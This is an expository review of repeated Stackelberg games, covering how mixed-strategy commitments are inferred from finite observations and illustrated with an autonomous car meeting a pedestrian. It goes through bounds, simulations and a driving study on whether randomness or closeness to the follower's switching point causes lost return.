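# Does Randomness Make an AI Agent's Commitments Harder to Read? Results from Repeated Stackelberg Games

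## Commitment, mixed strategies and what a counterparty can see

A Stackelberg game is a game-theoretic model in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy before the other player, the follower, responds. The model comes from the economics of oligopoly, where a firm that can commit to a production quantity before its rival chooses can earn more than it would if both chose at once. Security planners later adopted it for problems where an attacker can watch the defender for a while before picking a target. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) lists systems in use for Los Angeles airport, air-marshal scheduling and US Coast Guard patrols. The model also fits software agents fairly naturally, because developers settle how an agent behaves before it interacts with anyone.

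A player using a pure strategy takes the same action every time, while a player using a mixed strategy draws each action from a probability distribution. A leader with strategy x takes action i with probability x(i). When the leader takes action i and the follower takes action j, the leader earns A(i, j) and the follower earns B(i, j). A follower that knows x expects to earn Σ x(i)B(i, j) from action j, summing over the leader's actions, and its best response is the j that makes this sum largest. The leader's Stackelberg value is the most it can earn by committing to a strategy that the follower knows exactly and best-responds to. In symbols, it is the maximum over x of Σ x(i)A(i, j*), where j* is the best response to x. When two actions tie for the follower, the usual convention, which matters below, is that the follower takes the one that is better for the leader.

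### Why a leader would commit to a mixture

*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses a small game to show why a leader might want to commit to choosing at random. The leader picks Up or Down and the follower picks Left or Right. The follower earns 1 for playing Left against Up or Right against Down, and nothing otherwise. If the follower plays Left, the leader earns 1 from Up and 0 from Down; if the follower plays Right, the leader earns 3 from Up and 2 from Down. Up therefore earns the leader 1 more than Down whatever the follower does. When both move at once, the leader plays Up, the follower expects this and plays Left, and the leader earns 1.

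If the leader can commit to Down instead, the follower prefers Right and the leader earns 2. The leader can do better by playing Down with probability 0.51 and Up with probability 0.49. The follower still prefers Right, which earns it 0.51 rather than the 0.49 from Left, and the leader earns 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. As the probability of Down falls towards one half, the leader's payoff rises towards 2.5. The leader earns more than 2 because it plays Up, the tempting action, almost half the time while the follower still plays Right.

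The commitment must be binding. A leader that only says it will play Down would gain 1 by switching, and a follower that knows this will play Left anyway. The follower must also learn the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. If the leader tosses a coin and then visibly commits to the resulting action, the follower responds to each action separately and the leader can never average more than 2.

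Conitzer also explains why being able to commit to a mixed strategy does not leave a leader worse off than moving simultaneously. In any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. If the leader commits to its equilibrium strategy, the follower's equilibrium strategy is still a best response. The leader can therefore expect at least its equilibrium payoff, provided that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor or the leader can break them with a small adjustment. Committing to a pure strategy has no such guarantee, since a player who commits to Rock in rock-paper-scissors will lose to Paper.

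### The car and the pedestrian

*When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (Karabag, Smith and colleagues, 2023) applies the same logic to an autonomous car. The car has right of way and is driving in its lane towards a pedestrian who is standing close to the road and wants to cross. The car and the pedestrian must act at the same moment. Getting across is worth 2 to the pedestrian, minus 1 for the risk of a jaywalking fine if they step out before the car has yielded. The car gains 2 if it drives on without stopping and loses 8 if it makes an emergency stop. In each cell below, the car's payoff comes first.

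| | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian crosses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car stops | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Car proceeds | 2, 0 | −8, 1 |

The car is the leader because each version of its software fixes the probability p that it stops. A pedestrian who knows p expects 2p from waiting and 1 from crossing, since crossing yields 1 whatever the car does. Waiting is better when 2p > 1, so the switching point, the leader probability at which the follower's best response changes, is p = 1/2.

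Above the switching point, the pedestrian waits, and the car earns 0 when it stops and 2 when it proceeds, so it averages 2(1 − p). Below it, the pedestrian crosses, and the car averages −8(1 − p).

| Stopping probability p | Pedestrian's best response | Car's average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (always proceeds) | Cross | −8 |
| 0.25 | Cross | −6 |
| 0.49 | Cross | −4.08 |
| 0.51 | Wait | 0.98 |
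| 0.75 | Wait | 0.50 |
| 1 (always stops) | Wait | 0 |

A car with a known p just above one half earns nearly 1 per meeting, while the better of the two pure strategies earns nothing. The car gains from mixing because it proceeds as often as it can without making it worthwhile for the pedestrian to step out.

Without commitment, the same game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. If the car stops, the pedestrian waits; if the pedestrian waits, the car does better to proceed; if the car proceeds, the pedestrian crosses; and if the pedestrian crosses, the car does better to stop. In the only equilibrium, the car stops half the time, the pedestrian waits four times in five, and the car's average payoff is 0. The car drives almost the same way in the commitment solution, but the pedestrian waits every time, and this alone raises the car's average payoff to about 1.

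At exactly p = 1/2, the pedestrian is indifferent between waiting, which gives the car an average payoff of 1, and crossing, which gives it −4. The convention of breaking ties in the leader's favour assumes that the pedestrian waits, so the Stackelberg value is exactly 1. A developer who doesn't trust that convention can set p just above one half, at 0.501, and reduce the car's payoff only slightly. Bulinski and colleagues call a commitment unstable when the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off, and the car's ideal commitment is unstable by a gap of 5. They prove that if the follower's payoffs are fixed and the leader's are drawn at random from any continuous distribution, then with probability one the best commitment is unique and is either pure or else mixed and unstable. So when a leader needs to randomise, its best strategy almost always leaves the follower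 with an equally good response that is worse for the leader.

### What the standard model lets the follower know

All of this assumes that the pedestrian knows p. In *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, Muthukumar and Sahai (2019) split this into two assumptions, that the follower knows the leader's probabilities exactly and that the follower is certain the leader will stick to them. They point out that neither holds when the number of interactions is finite. In a security setting, the attacker sees only where the guards stood on a certain number of days, not the probabilities used to place them.

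The pedestrian is in the same position. They see a car stop once and then drive on twice. A car that stops with probability p = 0.51 produces that sequence with probability 0.122, and a car with p = 0.49 produces it with probability 0.127. The two cars call for opposite responses, but three observations are almost no help in telling them apart.

Garrido-Merchán (2026) states in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that a leader whose policy the follower cannot observe is not a leader. If pedestrians' behaviour doesn't depend on p at all, the car is back in the simultaneous game, even if its software never changes p.

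In *LLM-Stackelberg Games*, Zhu (2025) writes that followers in practice more commonly observe a realised action than a mixed strategy, and defines the follower's best response accordingly. In his example, a language model reads a possibly fraudulent email and then decides what to do about it, so the follower sees the leader's current action and not only past ones. This would be very bad for the car. If a screen on the bonnet showed whether the car had drawn "stop" or "proceed" for the current meeting, the pedestrian would wait on "stop" and cross on "proceed", and a car with p = 0.51 would average −3.92. The car could then do no better than to stop every time and earn 0. The car benefits when the pedestrian can see a long record of earlier meetings but has no advance notice of the current action.

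### Three meanings of "hard to read"

When people say that a random agent is hard to read, they may be talking about any of three different difficulties.

One question is how many actions a follower must watch to estimate the probabilities well. If the draws are independent and p is the probability of a stop, the observed frequency of stops after n meetings has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which always shrinks as n grows. After a hundred meetings, the standard error is 0.05 for p = 0.51 and about 0.02 for p = 0.95.

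Prediction concerns only the next action. If a car stops with probability p = 0.51, a pedestrian who guesses that it will stop is right 51% of the time, and watching the car for longer does not improve that accuracy. The car isn't meant to be more predictable than this, as the screen on its bonnet shows.

A follower also has to verify that the agent keeps to its stated probabilities. The car's developer has a motive to cheat, because every stop for a waiting pedestrian forgoes a payoff of 2. Suppose the developer announces p = 0.51 but ships p = 0.45. As long as pedestrians believe the announcement and wait, the car averages 1.10 instead of 0.98, while the pedestrians, who would now do better to cross, lose 0.1 each time. Over a hundred meetings, the honest car stops about 51 times and the dishonest one about 45 times, with a standard deviation of 5 in either case, so the shortfall could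 easily be luck. By contrast, if a car promises always to stop, everyone knows the promise was false as soon as it drives on once.

These difficulties do not always occur together. If a car's developer publishes source code that shows p = 0.51, and the random number generator is trustworthy, a counterparty has nothing to estimate, but the car's next action is still close to a coin toss. The standard model describes this case, and the car does very well in it.

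A car that states a stopping probability of one half might simply alternate between stopping and proceeding. A pedestrian who keeps a tally would confirm the stated frequency sooner than with independent draws, because the numbers of stops and non-stops never differ by more than one. But pedestrians who notice the pattern can predict every move. They wait when a stop is due and cross when it isn't, and the car averages −4. Alternation is a realistic failure for an AI agent. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) examined models in a version of matching pennies, in which one player wins if two choices match and the other wins if they differ. It found that models with access to their own past choices produced alternation, quotas or persistent choices where independent draws were called for. An opponent in that game uses any regularity it finds against the model. The car, however, benefits when pedestrians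 learn its probabilities and loses when they can predict its next move.

How predictable an agent is also depends on what the observer can measure. Karabag and colleagues note that a car's decision to stop might be a deterministic function of its exact distance from the pedestrian. An engineer with the sensor log could then predict the decision perfectly, but a pedestrian who can't judge the distance that finely sees the car stop only sometimes and might as well treat the decision as random.

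Finally, a follower can estimate a leader's policy accurately and still have no assurance that the leader will keep to it. With ten thousand recorded meetings, a follower can estimate a stopping probability of about one half with a standard error of 0.005, but only for the software version that was running at the time. An overnight update can make the estimate obsolete. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, says it has been trying to make its cars more "confidently assertive", for example, as the Wall Street Journal reported in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). Garrido-Merchán makes the general point that a leader that can be retrained is not committed, so the credibility of a learned system depends more on its training pipeline than on the game.

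### The question and three answers to it

Explanations differ on how much of its Stackelberg value an agent loses when it keeps to a random policy that its counterparty has to infer from past actions. Karabag and colleagues tie the loss to randomness. Their upper bound on the inferability gap, the difference between the leader's return with a known strategy and with an inferred one, falls to zero as the strategy becomes deterministic. Muthukumar and Sahai attribute the loss to the switching point, where a small estimation error is enough to change the follower's response, and have the leader move its strategy slightly away from that point. Fudenberg and Levine's *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992) suggests that the loss is small for a sufficiently patient leader. If the observed outcomes statistically identify the leader's strategy, then for generic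 payoffs its equilibrium payoff converges to the Stackelberg value as the weight it puts on the future approaches the weight it puts on the present. The car example alone can't separate the first two explanations, because raising p above one half makes the car less random and also moves it further from the switching point.

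## The case that randomness makes a commitment harder to infer

Karabag and colleagues argue that a follower that learns about a leader from a finite record estimates the leader's strategy with some error, and that the error is larger when the strategy is more random. Because of this error, the follower may choose a response that the leader did not want. They conclude that an agent that meets its counterparties a limited number of times may earn more from a less random strategy than from the strategy that would be best if everyone knew it.

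The argument is about agents that benefit from being understood, such as a car that stops slightly more than half the time. Privacy researchers have used the same measure of randomness for the opposite purpose, for instance to make a household's behaviour harder to infer from its smart meter.

### Randomness and estimation error

Suppose the leader draws independently from x at each interaction. The stochasticity level of its strategy is

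ν(x) = √( Σ x(i)(1 − x(i)) ).

The measure ν is zero for a pure strategy and largest when all actions are equally likely. The car has two actions, so ν = √(2p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the car stops. This gives 0.707 at p = 0.5, 0.693 at p = 0.6, 0.612 at p = 0.75 and 0.424 at p = 0.9. The measure changes little near p = 0.5, and moving p from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers it by only 2%.

Before interaction k, the follower has seen k − 1 actions. A frequency-counting follower takes the observed frequencies as its estimate x̂ of the leader's strategy. The number of times that action i has come up is a binomial variable with variance (k − 1)x(i)(1 − x(i)). Dividing the count by k − 1 to get a frequency divides the variance by (k − 1)², which leaves x(i)(1 − x(i))/(k − 1). Adding this up over the leader's actions gives the expected squared distance between the estimate and the truth:

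E‖x̂ − x‖² = ν(x)² / (k − 1).

This is an equality rather than a bound, and it is the most secure part of the argument. For a record of a given length, a more random strategy produces a larger error. The typical error is ν/√(k − 1), so a follower needs four times as many observations to halve it.

The inferability gap at interaction k is SR(x) − IR_k(x), where SR(x) is the leader's expected return when the follower knows x and IR_k(x) is the leader's expected return when the follower responds to its estimate of x. The comparison starts at k = 2 because the follower has no earlier interactions from which to estimate x at k = 1. *Encouraging Inferable Behavior for Autonomy* (2023), an earlier version of the work, used the name "inferability loss" for the same gap.

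Both terms in the gap refer to the same strategy, so a strategy can have a small gap and still perform poorly. For example, a car that never stops has no gap after one observation, but it averages −8 whether pedestrians know its policy or infer it.

### From estimation error to lost return

How much the leader loses from an estimation error depends on how the follower responds to its estimate. Karabag and colleagues begin with a softmax follower, which makes mistakes, but makes those that lose a lot of payoff less often than those that lose a little. It plays action j with probability proportional to exp(λu(j)), where u(j) is the payoff it expects from j and λ measures its rationality. At λ = 0 it chooses uniformly at random, and as λ grows it approaches a best response. A pedestrian who knows that p = 0.6 expects a payoff 0.2 higher from waiting than from crossing. With λ = 5 this pedestrian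 still crosses 27% of the time, and with λ = 100 almost never.

A softmax follower shifts its behaviour gradually as its estimate shifts, which makes the loss easy to bound. Let the leader have m actions and the follower r actions, and rescale each player's payoffs so that the best and worst differ by 1. If the estimate is off by a distance δ, the follower's mixture moves by at most λδ√(mr)/2. If the follower's mixture moves by a distance η, the leader's return changes by at most η√r/2. Combining the two limits and inserting the typical estimation error gives

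SR(x) − IR_k(x) ≤ λ r √m · ν(x) / (4√(k − 1)).

The right-hand side falls to zero as the strategy becomes deterministic. It also falls as the record grows, and its sum over K interactions grows only as √K, so the average loss per interaction tends to zero. A small λ also lowers it, because the follower then gives little weight to what it has seen and is less easily misled by it.

This bound is useless for a perfectly rational follower, since λ is infinite. A rational pedestrian's response jumps at the switching point instead of shifting gradually, so rational followers need a different proof. The leader's possible strategies divide into regions, each with a single best response for the follower. Let d(x) be the distance from x to the nearest boundary, which in the car game is the switching point. If the follower's estimate is in the same region as x, the follower responds correctly and the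 leader loses nothing. Otherwise, the leader loses at most 1, the full range of its payoffs. The gap is therefore at most the probability that the estimate falls outside x's region.

That can happen only if the estimation error is at least d. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a non-negative quantity reaches d is at most its mean divided by d, and the mean error is at most ν/√(k − 1). Hence

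SR(x) − IR_k(x) ≤ ν(x) / (d(x)√(k − 1)).

In the car game, d = √2(p − 1/2) for p above one half. The factors of √2 cancel, so the bound is the standard error of the observed stopping frequency divided by p − 1/2.

Karabag and colleagues point out that Markov's inequality gives a loose bound here. A tighter inequality bounds the probability of a wrong response by a quantity that falls exponentially with (k − 1)d², so the leader's total loss stays below a fixed amount however long the game goes on. That amount depends on the strategy and is large for strategies close to a boundary.

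The argument extends to two further settings. In the first, a pedestrian sorts cars into two types, those that stop 99% of the time and those that proceed 99% of the time, and responds to the more likely type. The bound for rational followers still holds, but d is now the distance to the point where the classification flips. The second setting is a game that moves through several states. Its softmax follower looks only one step ahead and keeps a separate tally for each state. If every state comes up often enough and each encounter has a steady chance of ending, the gap falls to ε with high probability after on the order of 1/ε² interactions, ignoring logarithmic factors.

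### A game that needs about 1/ε² interactions

Upper bounds limit the loss but do not prove that one occurs, so Karabag and colleagues construct a game to show that it can. The game keeps the pedestrian's payoffs and simplifies the car's. The car earns 1 if it proceeds while the pedestrian waits and 0 otherwise. The Stackelberg value is 1/2, and the car approaches it as its stopping probability falls towards 1/2.

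They prove that if a strategy's return under full information is within ε of 1/2, its inferability gap is at least ε at every interaction up to about 1/(32ε²). The exact threshold is (1 − 20ε + 128ε² + 80ε³ − 400ε⁴)/(32ε²). For ε = 0.01 this is 254 interactions, and for ε = 0.001 it is about 30,600.

The proof compares two cars. One stops with probability 1/2 + ε, so the pedestrian should wait, and the other stops with probability 1/2 − ε, so the pedestrian should cross. A pedestrian who waits only after seeing mostly stops will wait for the second car at most half the time, which limits that car's return to about 1/4. But after k − 1 draws, the two cars' records are so similar that, under any rule the pedestrian uses, the probability of waiting differs between the cars by at most √(8ε²(k − 1)/(1 − 4ε²)). This difference is small while k is small compared with 1/ε², so the first car also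 earns close to 1/4 instead of nearly 1/2.

The threshold is conservative. By a normal approximation, the gap for a car with p = 0.51 in this game falls below 0.01 only after about 10,000 observations, not 254. Still, the upper and lower bounds on the required number both grow like 1/ε², up to a logarithmic factor.

The result covers near-optimal strategies in one game. It doesn't show that every random strategy takes this long to learn. The proof also depends on the two cars lying on opposite sides of a switching point.

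### The car and a pedestrian who counts

In the original car game, the loss can be calculated exactly. Let the pedestrian be a frequency-counting follower who waits if the car has stopped in most earlier meetings and crosses if it has not. For a car with p above one half, let q be the probability of a misleading sample, one in which the car has mostly proceeded. Only the meetings in which the car proceeds affect its return, with the usual payoffs of 2 and −8. Its own current action is independent of the record, so its expected return is

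(1 − p)(2(1 − q) − 8q) = (1 − p)(2 − 10q).

After one observation, q is 1 − p. For longer records, it is a binomial probability. The table uses odd numbers of observations to avoid ties.

| Stopping probability p | Return if p is known | After 1 observation | After 5 | After 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.51 | 0.98 | −1.42 | −1.38 | −1.32 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | −0.80 | −0.47 | −0.05 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.13 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
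| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After one observation, the cars that randomise rank in the opposite order to their full-information ranking, and those with p = 0.51, 0.6 and 0.75 all do worse than a car that always stops.

For a random car to beat one that always stops, 2 − 10q must be positive, meaning fewer than one sample in five misleads the pedestrian. Considering only odd numbers of observations, the car with p = 0.6 first meets that condition after 17. It overtakes the car with p = 0.9 after 27 and the car with p = 0.75 after about 50. The car with p = 0.51, which is nearly ideal when pedestrians know its policy, needs about 1,800 observations before it earns anything.

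The best stopping probability therefore depends on the length of the record. It is 0.9 after one observation, about 0.80 after five and about 0.73 after fifteen, with returns of 0.10, 0.28 and 0.47. This supports the advice to randomise less when counterparties have seen little, but it doesn't support giving up randomness altogether, because the best car drives on one time in ten against a pedestrian who has seen only one action.

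The general bound is much less informative than this calculation. For p = 0.6 and 15 observations, ν/(d√15) is 1.26, where payoffs span a range of 1. In the car's own payoffs, the bound allows a loss of 12.6, but the largest possible loss is 10 and the actual loss is 0.85. The bound falls below the largest possible loss only after 24 observations, and it doesn't guarantee this car a positive return until 3,750, although the car's return is already positive after 17. At p = 0.9, the bound allows a loss of 1.94 after 15 observations, while the actual loss is less than 0.0001. The bound is this loose because Markov's inequality greatly overstates the chance of a misleading sample, and the proof then assumes the largest possible loss for every such sample.

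### Simulated games

Karabag and colleagues also simulated the car game with softmax pedestrians, using 10,000 runs of 100 interactions for each strategy. Against a pedestrian with λ = 100 who knows the car's stopping probability p, the best p is 0.53. When the pedestrian had to infer p, the average return of the car with p = 0.53 was still lower after 100 interactions than that of more deterministic cars. The example of a strict frequency-counter helps explain why. After 99 observations of this car, such a pedestrian still crosses about 27% of the time, and the car's expected return is −0.35.

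With λ = 5, the best known stopping probability is 0.77, since the car needs a larger margin against a pedestrian who makes more mistakes. Cars with p = 0.8 and p = 0.9 again did better early on. The gaps were smaller than with λ = 100, as expected from the bound for softmax followers.

The car game was chosen to illustrate the problem, so a test on randomly generated games is more informative. The team generated 10,000 games in which each player has four actions. They drew the leader's payoffs uniformly between 0 and 1, and made each of the follower's payoffs the average of the leader's payoff and an independent uniform draw, so the two players' interests are partly aligned. For each game they searched for the strategy that maximises SR(x) − cν(x)², where c sets the penalty on randomness, and tried c = 0, 1, 10 and 100. They used gradient descent, which could stop at a local optimum. They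 then simulated 100 interactions with a softmax follower at λ = 100, and repeated this 100 times per game.

With c = 100, the search produced deterministic strategies, which reached their final average return as soon as the follower had seen one action. They had the highest average return for about the first 45 interactions. After that, the strategies found with no penalty did better, although they still had an inferability gap at the end of the run.

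The differences are small, with average returns roughly between 0.66 and 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the choice of penalty matters far less in a typical random game than the choice of p does for the car. The construction also somewhat favours the hypothesis, because a leader whose interests partly match the follower's usually benefits when the follower reads its commitment correctly. The penalty may also have improved early returns for a reason other than lower randomness. Bulinski and colleagues proved that a mixed optimum in a random game is almost always unstable, so wherever the unpenalised search started from a mixed strategy, that strategy was also at a switching point.

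### Drivers at a simulated junction

The same team tested the idea on 24 people aged 19 to 31, who drove a simulated car through a turn while an autonomous car approached. The payoffs matched those of the pedestrian game, and the human driver chose whether to stop for the other car or go first. A driver who did not finish the turn within the time limit earned nothing. The autonomous car stopped with a fixed probability of 0.1, 0.25, 0.4, 0.6, 0.75 or 0.9, independently each time.

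After some training turns, each participant met two of these six types 15 times each, which makes 48 participant-type pairings, or eight per type on average. Participants were told to collect as much virtual reward as they could. Before each interaction, they estimated the chance that the other car would stop and rated their confidence on a five-point scale. Afterward, they saw the outcome.

For most types, the average estimate converged on the true probability, and it did so quickly at 0.1 and 0.9. Estimates for the more random types varied more from driver to driver, in line with the error formula. At 0.1, however, the average stayed too high because the driver's estimates in two pairings remained well above 50%, even though the observed frequency had settled near 10%.

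The car with p = 0.6 earned less than the cars with p = 0.75 and p = 0.9, although it would earn the most if drivers knew each car's policy. Its average return was negative, so a car that always stopped would have done better. The counting model predicts roughly this result. If a driver counts frequencies and settles ties with a coin toss, the cars' average returns over interactions 2 to 15 would be −0.40 at p = 0.6, 0.25 at p = 0.75 and 0.18 at p = 0.9.

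However, most drivers began with an estimate of 50%, although they had been told only that the car's type was arbitrary, and their early estimates stayed closer to 50% than the observed frequencies did. The formula ν²/(k − 1) describes an unbiased count, so it leaves out this anchoring. In this game, 50% is also the switching point, so a driver who kept that estimate would have had little reason to prefer either action.

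Confidence also did not follow the stochasticity level closely. The types with p = 0.4 and p = 0.6 have the same ν, but the drivers' final average confidence was 4.14 for the first and 3.77 for the second. For p = 0.25 and p = 0.75, which also share a ν, it was 3.71 and 4.22. With around eight drivers per type, differences of this size may well be noise.

The three car types with probabilities below one half did better than they would have if drivers had known those probabilities. With that knowledge, the driver's best response is to go first, and the cars would have averaged −7.2, −6 and −4.8. The team gives two reasons for the difference. Some drivers misread the car and stopped for it, which spared it an emergency stop. Drivers also stopped more often than their observations justified, so these cars did better than they would have even against drivers who responded optimally to what they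 had seen.

Karabag and colleagues are inconsistent about the size of the car's return. When p is just above 0.5, they put the full-information return at about 1 in the pedestrian example but at about 0.5 in their account of the driving study. Both use the same payoff table, which implies 1. The account of the study also gives the car a reward of 1 for driving on past a stopped driver, but the table gives 2. The return of 0.5 and the reward of 1 may both come from an older table, but this is a guess. The size of the reward matters somewhat for the negative return at p = 0.6. With a reward of 2, the return is negative if drivers go first more than 20% of the time when the car proceeds. With a reward of 1, the threshold is 11%.

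### Whether the gap rises with randomness

The bounds are upper limits that rise with ν. They guarantee a small inferability gap when ν is small and the other terms stay fixed, but they allow the gap to be zero even when ν is large.

A commitment can be as random as possible and still have no inferability gap. Suppose the jaywalking fine is 3 instead of 1, so that crossing always yields the pedestrian −1. Waiting is better for every p, so even a pedestrian who has badly misjudged the car will wait. The car can toss a fair coin at every meeting, which gives it the highest possible ν, and its inferability gap is zero from the start.

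The original game contains a sharper counterexample. Cars with p = 0.4 and p = 0.6 have the same stochasticity level and are equally far from the switching point, so the theorem gives them the same bound. After 15 observations by a frequency-counting pedestrian, the car with p = 0.6 has a gap of 0.85. The car with p = 0.4 has a gap of −1.28, because it earns −3.52 instead of the −4.80 it would earn if the pedestrian knew its policy. The pedestrian misreads each car with probability 0.21, but a misreading hurts the car with p = 0.6 and helps the car with p = 0.4. The more aggressive cars in the driving study gained from confusion for the same reason.

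Karabag and colleagues also give an example with no switching point, a "tug of war" in which each player picks a number from a normal distribution. The leader earns 1 if the sum falls between 0.01 and 5, and the follower earns 1 if it falls between −5 and −0.01. A follower that knows the leader's average can cancel it and centre the sum in the middle of the follower's interval. The leader then wins only when its own randomness moves the sum into the leader's interval, so its best standard deviation is fairly large, about 4.8, and with it the leader wins 24% of the rounds.

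A follower that must estimate the leader's average adds its own error to the sum. After one observation, this error has the same variance as the leader's draw, so the total variance doubles. This is too much noise for a leader with a standard deviation of 4.8, and its winning rate drops to 22%. But a leader with a standard deviation of 3 wins 24% of the time, compared with 19% against a fully informed follower, because the follower's error adds noise that the leader lacked. The less random leader does better early on, as the paper emphasises, by gaining from the follower's mistakes. If the leader could choose its standard deviation for that one round, about 3.4 would restore its full-information return exactly.

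Misreading also helps leaders in purely competitive games, where anything that hurts the follower benefits a leader that plays its equilibrium mixture. The case for low randomness therefore depends on the leader wanting the follower to respond as it would if it read the commitment correctly. This condition holds for the car above one half, and probably for many agents whose developers want users to rely on them. Using a different method, Muthukumar and Sahai similarly find that both players have an incentive to make the leader's strategy easier to learn when samples are few.

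Despite the counterexamples, low randomness has one practical advantage when a developer doesn't know the follower's payoffs, and so may not know where the follower changes its response. Wherever that point is, the softmax bound is the same and a deterministic agent is fully inferable after one action. But a developer who wants to randomise heavily and still lose little has to know which mistakes followers are likely to make and how much loss those mistakes would cause.

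For cars above the switching point, the gap after one observation is 10(1 − p)². This gap rises with ν, but among these cars a higher ν always comes with a smaller d.

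## The case that the follower's switching point matters more than randomness

Muthukumar and Sahai also study a frequency-counting follower, but they trace the leader's loss to the switching point, where the best mixed commitment usually lies. If the switching point is the main problem, the leader can move its probabilities slightly away from it and remain almost as random as before.

### A loss that more observations do not repair

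Their simplest example gives each player two actions. The leader plays its first action with probability p. With that action, the leader gains 1 if the follower chooses response 1 and loses 1 if the follower chooses response 2. The leader's other action always earns 0. The follower prefers response 1 when p is below 1/2 and response 2 when p is above 1/2. Under full information, the leader's average payoff is therefore p up to 1/2 and −p beyond it. The Stackelberg value is 1/2, reached at p = 1/2, where the follower is assumed, by the usual convention, to break the tie in the leader's favour.

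Now suppose the follower has to estimate the leader's strategy by counting its observed actions. With an odd number of observations, the observed frequency is above one half exactly half the time, so the leader earns ½ × ½ − ½ × ½ = 0, however large that number is. With an even number, the count can be tied, which again favours the leader, so the leader earns half the probability of a tie. That is 0.25 after two observations and 0.04 after a hundred.

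More data makes the follower's estimates more accurate, but the leader's commitment is exactly at the switching point, so half of the estimates still fall on the wrong side, however narrow their spread becomes.

Muthukumar and Sahai prove a general version of this result for games where the leader has two actions and the follower has any number. If the best commitment is mixed and the leader's return jumps at that point, then as the record grows, the shortfall from the Stackelberg value tends to at least half the jump. The proof uses a version of the central limit theorem with an explicit error rate to show that about half the follower's estimates land just past the switching point. Estimates that land further away, where the follower might choose a third response, become exponentially rare. In the car game, the leader's return drops from 1 to −4 at p = 1/2. A car that stops exactly half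 the time therefore falls short by 2.5 and averages −1.5, however long pedestrians have watched it.

Bulinski and colleagues explain geometrically why an optimal mixed strategy falls at the follower's switching point. Among the leader strategies that draw one particular response, the leader's return is linear, so it is highest at a corner, which is either a pure strategy or a point where the follower is indifferent between responses. In their example, the follower wants to match the leader's action, so it switches when the leader plays its first action with probability p = 1/2. If the leader earns a or b from its first action, depending on the response, and c or d from its second, its best p is 0, 1/2 or 1. At 1/2, the leader earns the same from either response only if a + c = b + d, which has probability zero when payoffs are drawn from a continuous distribution.

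The problem doesn't arise in every game. If a, b, c and d are independent uniform draws, the best commitment in this game is mixed about 40% of the time, and otherwise the leader has no reason to randomise. Ties that barely hurt the leader are also uncommon when payoffs vary widely. If leader payoffs are uniform between −W and W, the probability that the optimum is mixed and the leader loses at most Δ from the tie is at most a constant multiple of Δ/W.

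### Older models of noisy commitment

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, had already concluded that even a leader that doesn't randomise loses its first-mover advantage when the follower's view of the leader's action is slightly unreliable. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) illustrates this with a game in which the leader chooses S or C, and the follower then chooses S or C after seeing a signal of the leader's choice that is wrong with probability ε. The leader's payoff is listed first.

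| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader plays S | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader plays C | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The follower wants to match the leader. With a perfect signal, the leader plays S and earns 4.80. But suppose the signal is wrong 1% of the time and the follower is certain that the leader plays S. The follower will then treat a signal of C as an error and play S anyway. A leader who expects this will switch to C, which always earns it 1.60 more. In the only pure-strategy equilibrium, both play C and the leader earns 3.20.

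Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on leaving out mixed equilibria. In one of these, the leader plays S with probability 1 − ε. A signal of C is then equally likely to be an error or a real C, and the follower responds to it with S only some of the time. For ε = 0.01, the leader earns about 4.78. The leader's small amount of randomness preserves the value of commitment because it stops the follower from dismissing a signal of C as an error.

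Huck and Müller had students play the game for five rounds, with a new partner each time and 20 leaders at each noise level. With 1% noise, the number of leaders who chose S rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the last. With 10% noise, it rose from 7 to 14. As players gained experience, they therefore moved towards the outcome Bagwell had ruled out. *The Fragility of Commitment* reports that, in theory, commitment also loses its value when the follower must pay a small cost to observe the leader, but regains it once players are boundedly rational.

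These models work by a different mechanism from the one in Muthukumar and Sahai. Bagwell's follower ignores the signal because it already believes it knows what the leader did, and the leader can exploit that belief. A follower that counts frequencies has no such belief and treats the record as accurate. The older results still qualify the claim that a follower can fully infer a deterministic leader's strategy from one action, because that claim assumes the follower sees the action correctly and doesn't dismiss it.

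### Moving the commitment inwards

A leader can avoid the switching point and lose little payoff if the follower has plenty of data. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, found that in generic games the leader's payoff from a mixed commitment is a single value, however the follower breaks ties. The leader can therefore get as close as it likes to the Stackelberg value with a strategy to which the follower has a strict best response. Muthukumar and Sahai add an analysis of how far to move from the switching point when the follower has seen N actions.

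In their two-action example, lowering p by δ costs the leader δ under full information. In return, the probability of a misreading falls roughly as exp(−cNδ²), for some constant c. The shift δ can shrink as the record grows, but it has to shrink more slowly than 1/√N, or the misreadings never die out. They choose a shift proportional to (m/N)^α, where m is the number of leader actions and α is any number below one half. The shortfall from the Stackelberg value is then at most of order

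(m/N)^α + exp(−cN^(1−2α)),

ignoring logarithmic factors. With α close to one half, the shortfall falls almost as fast as 1/√N, so a record four times as long roughly halves it.

For the two-action example, the best p at each record length can be calculated directly.

| Observations | Best p | Return at best p | Return at p = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.203 | 0 |
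| 101 | 0.40 | 0.383 | 0 |
| 1,001 | 0.46 | 0.455 | 0 |
| 10,001 | 0.485 | 0.484 | 0 |

The row for 101 observations is probably the clearest evidence against blaming randomness itself. Moving p from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers the stochasticity level by only 2%, but raises the leader's return from 0 to 0.383. A fully deterministic commitment earns only 0 at p = 0 and −1 at p = 1. The best commitment is a mixture at every record length.

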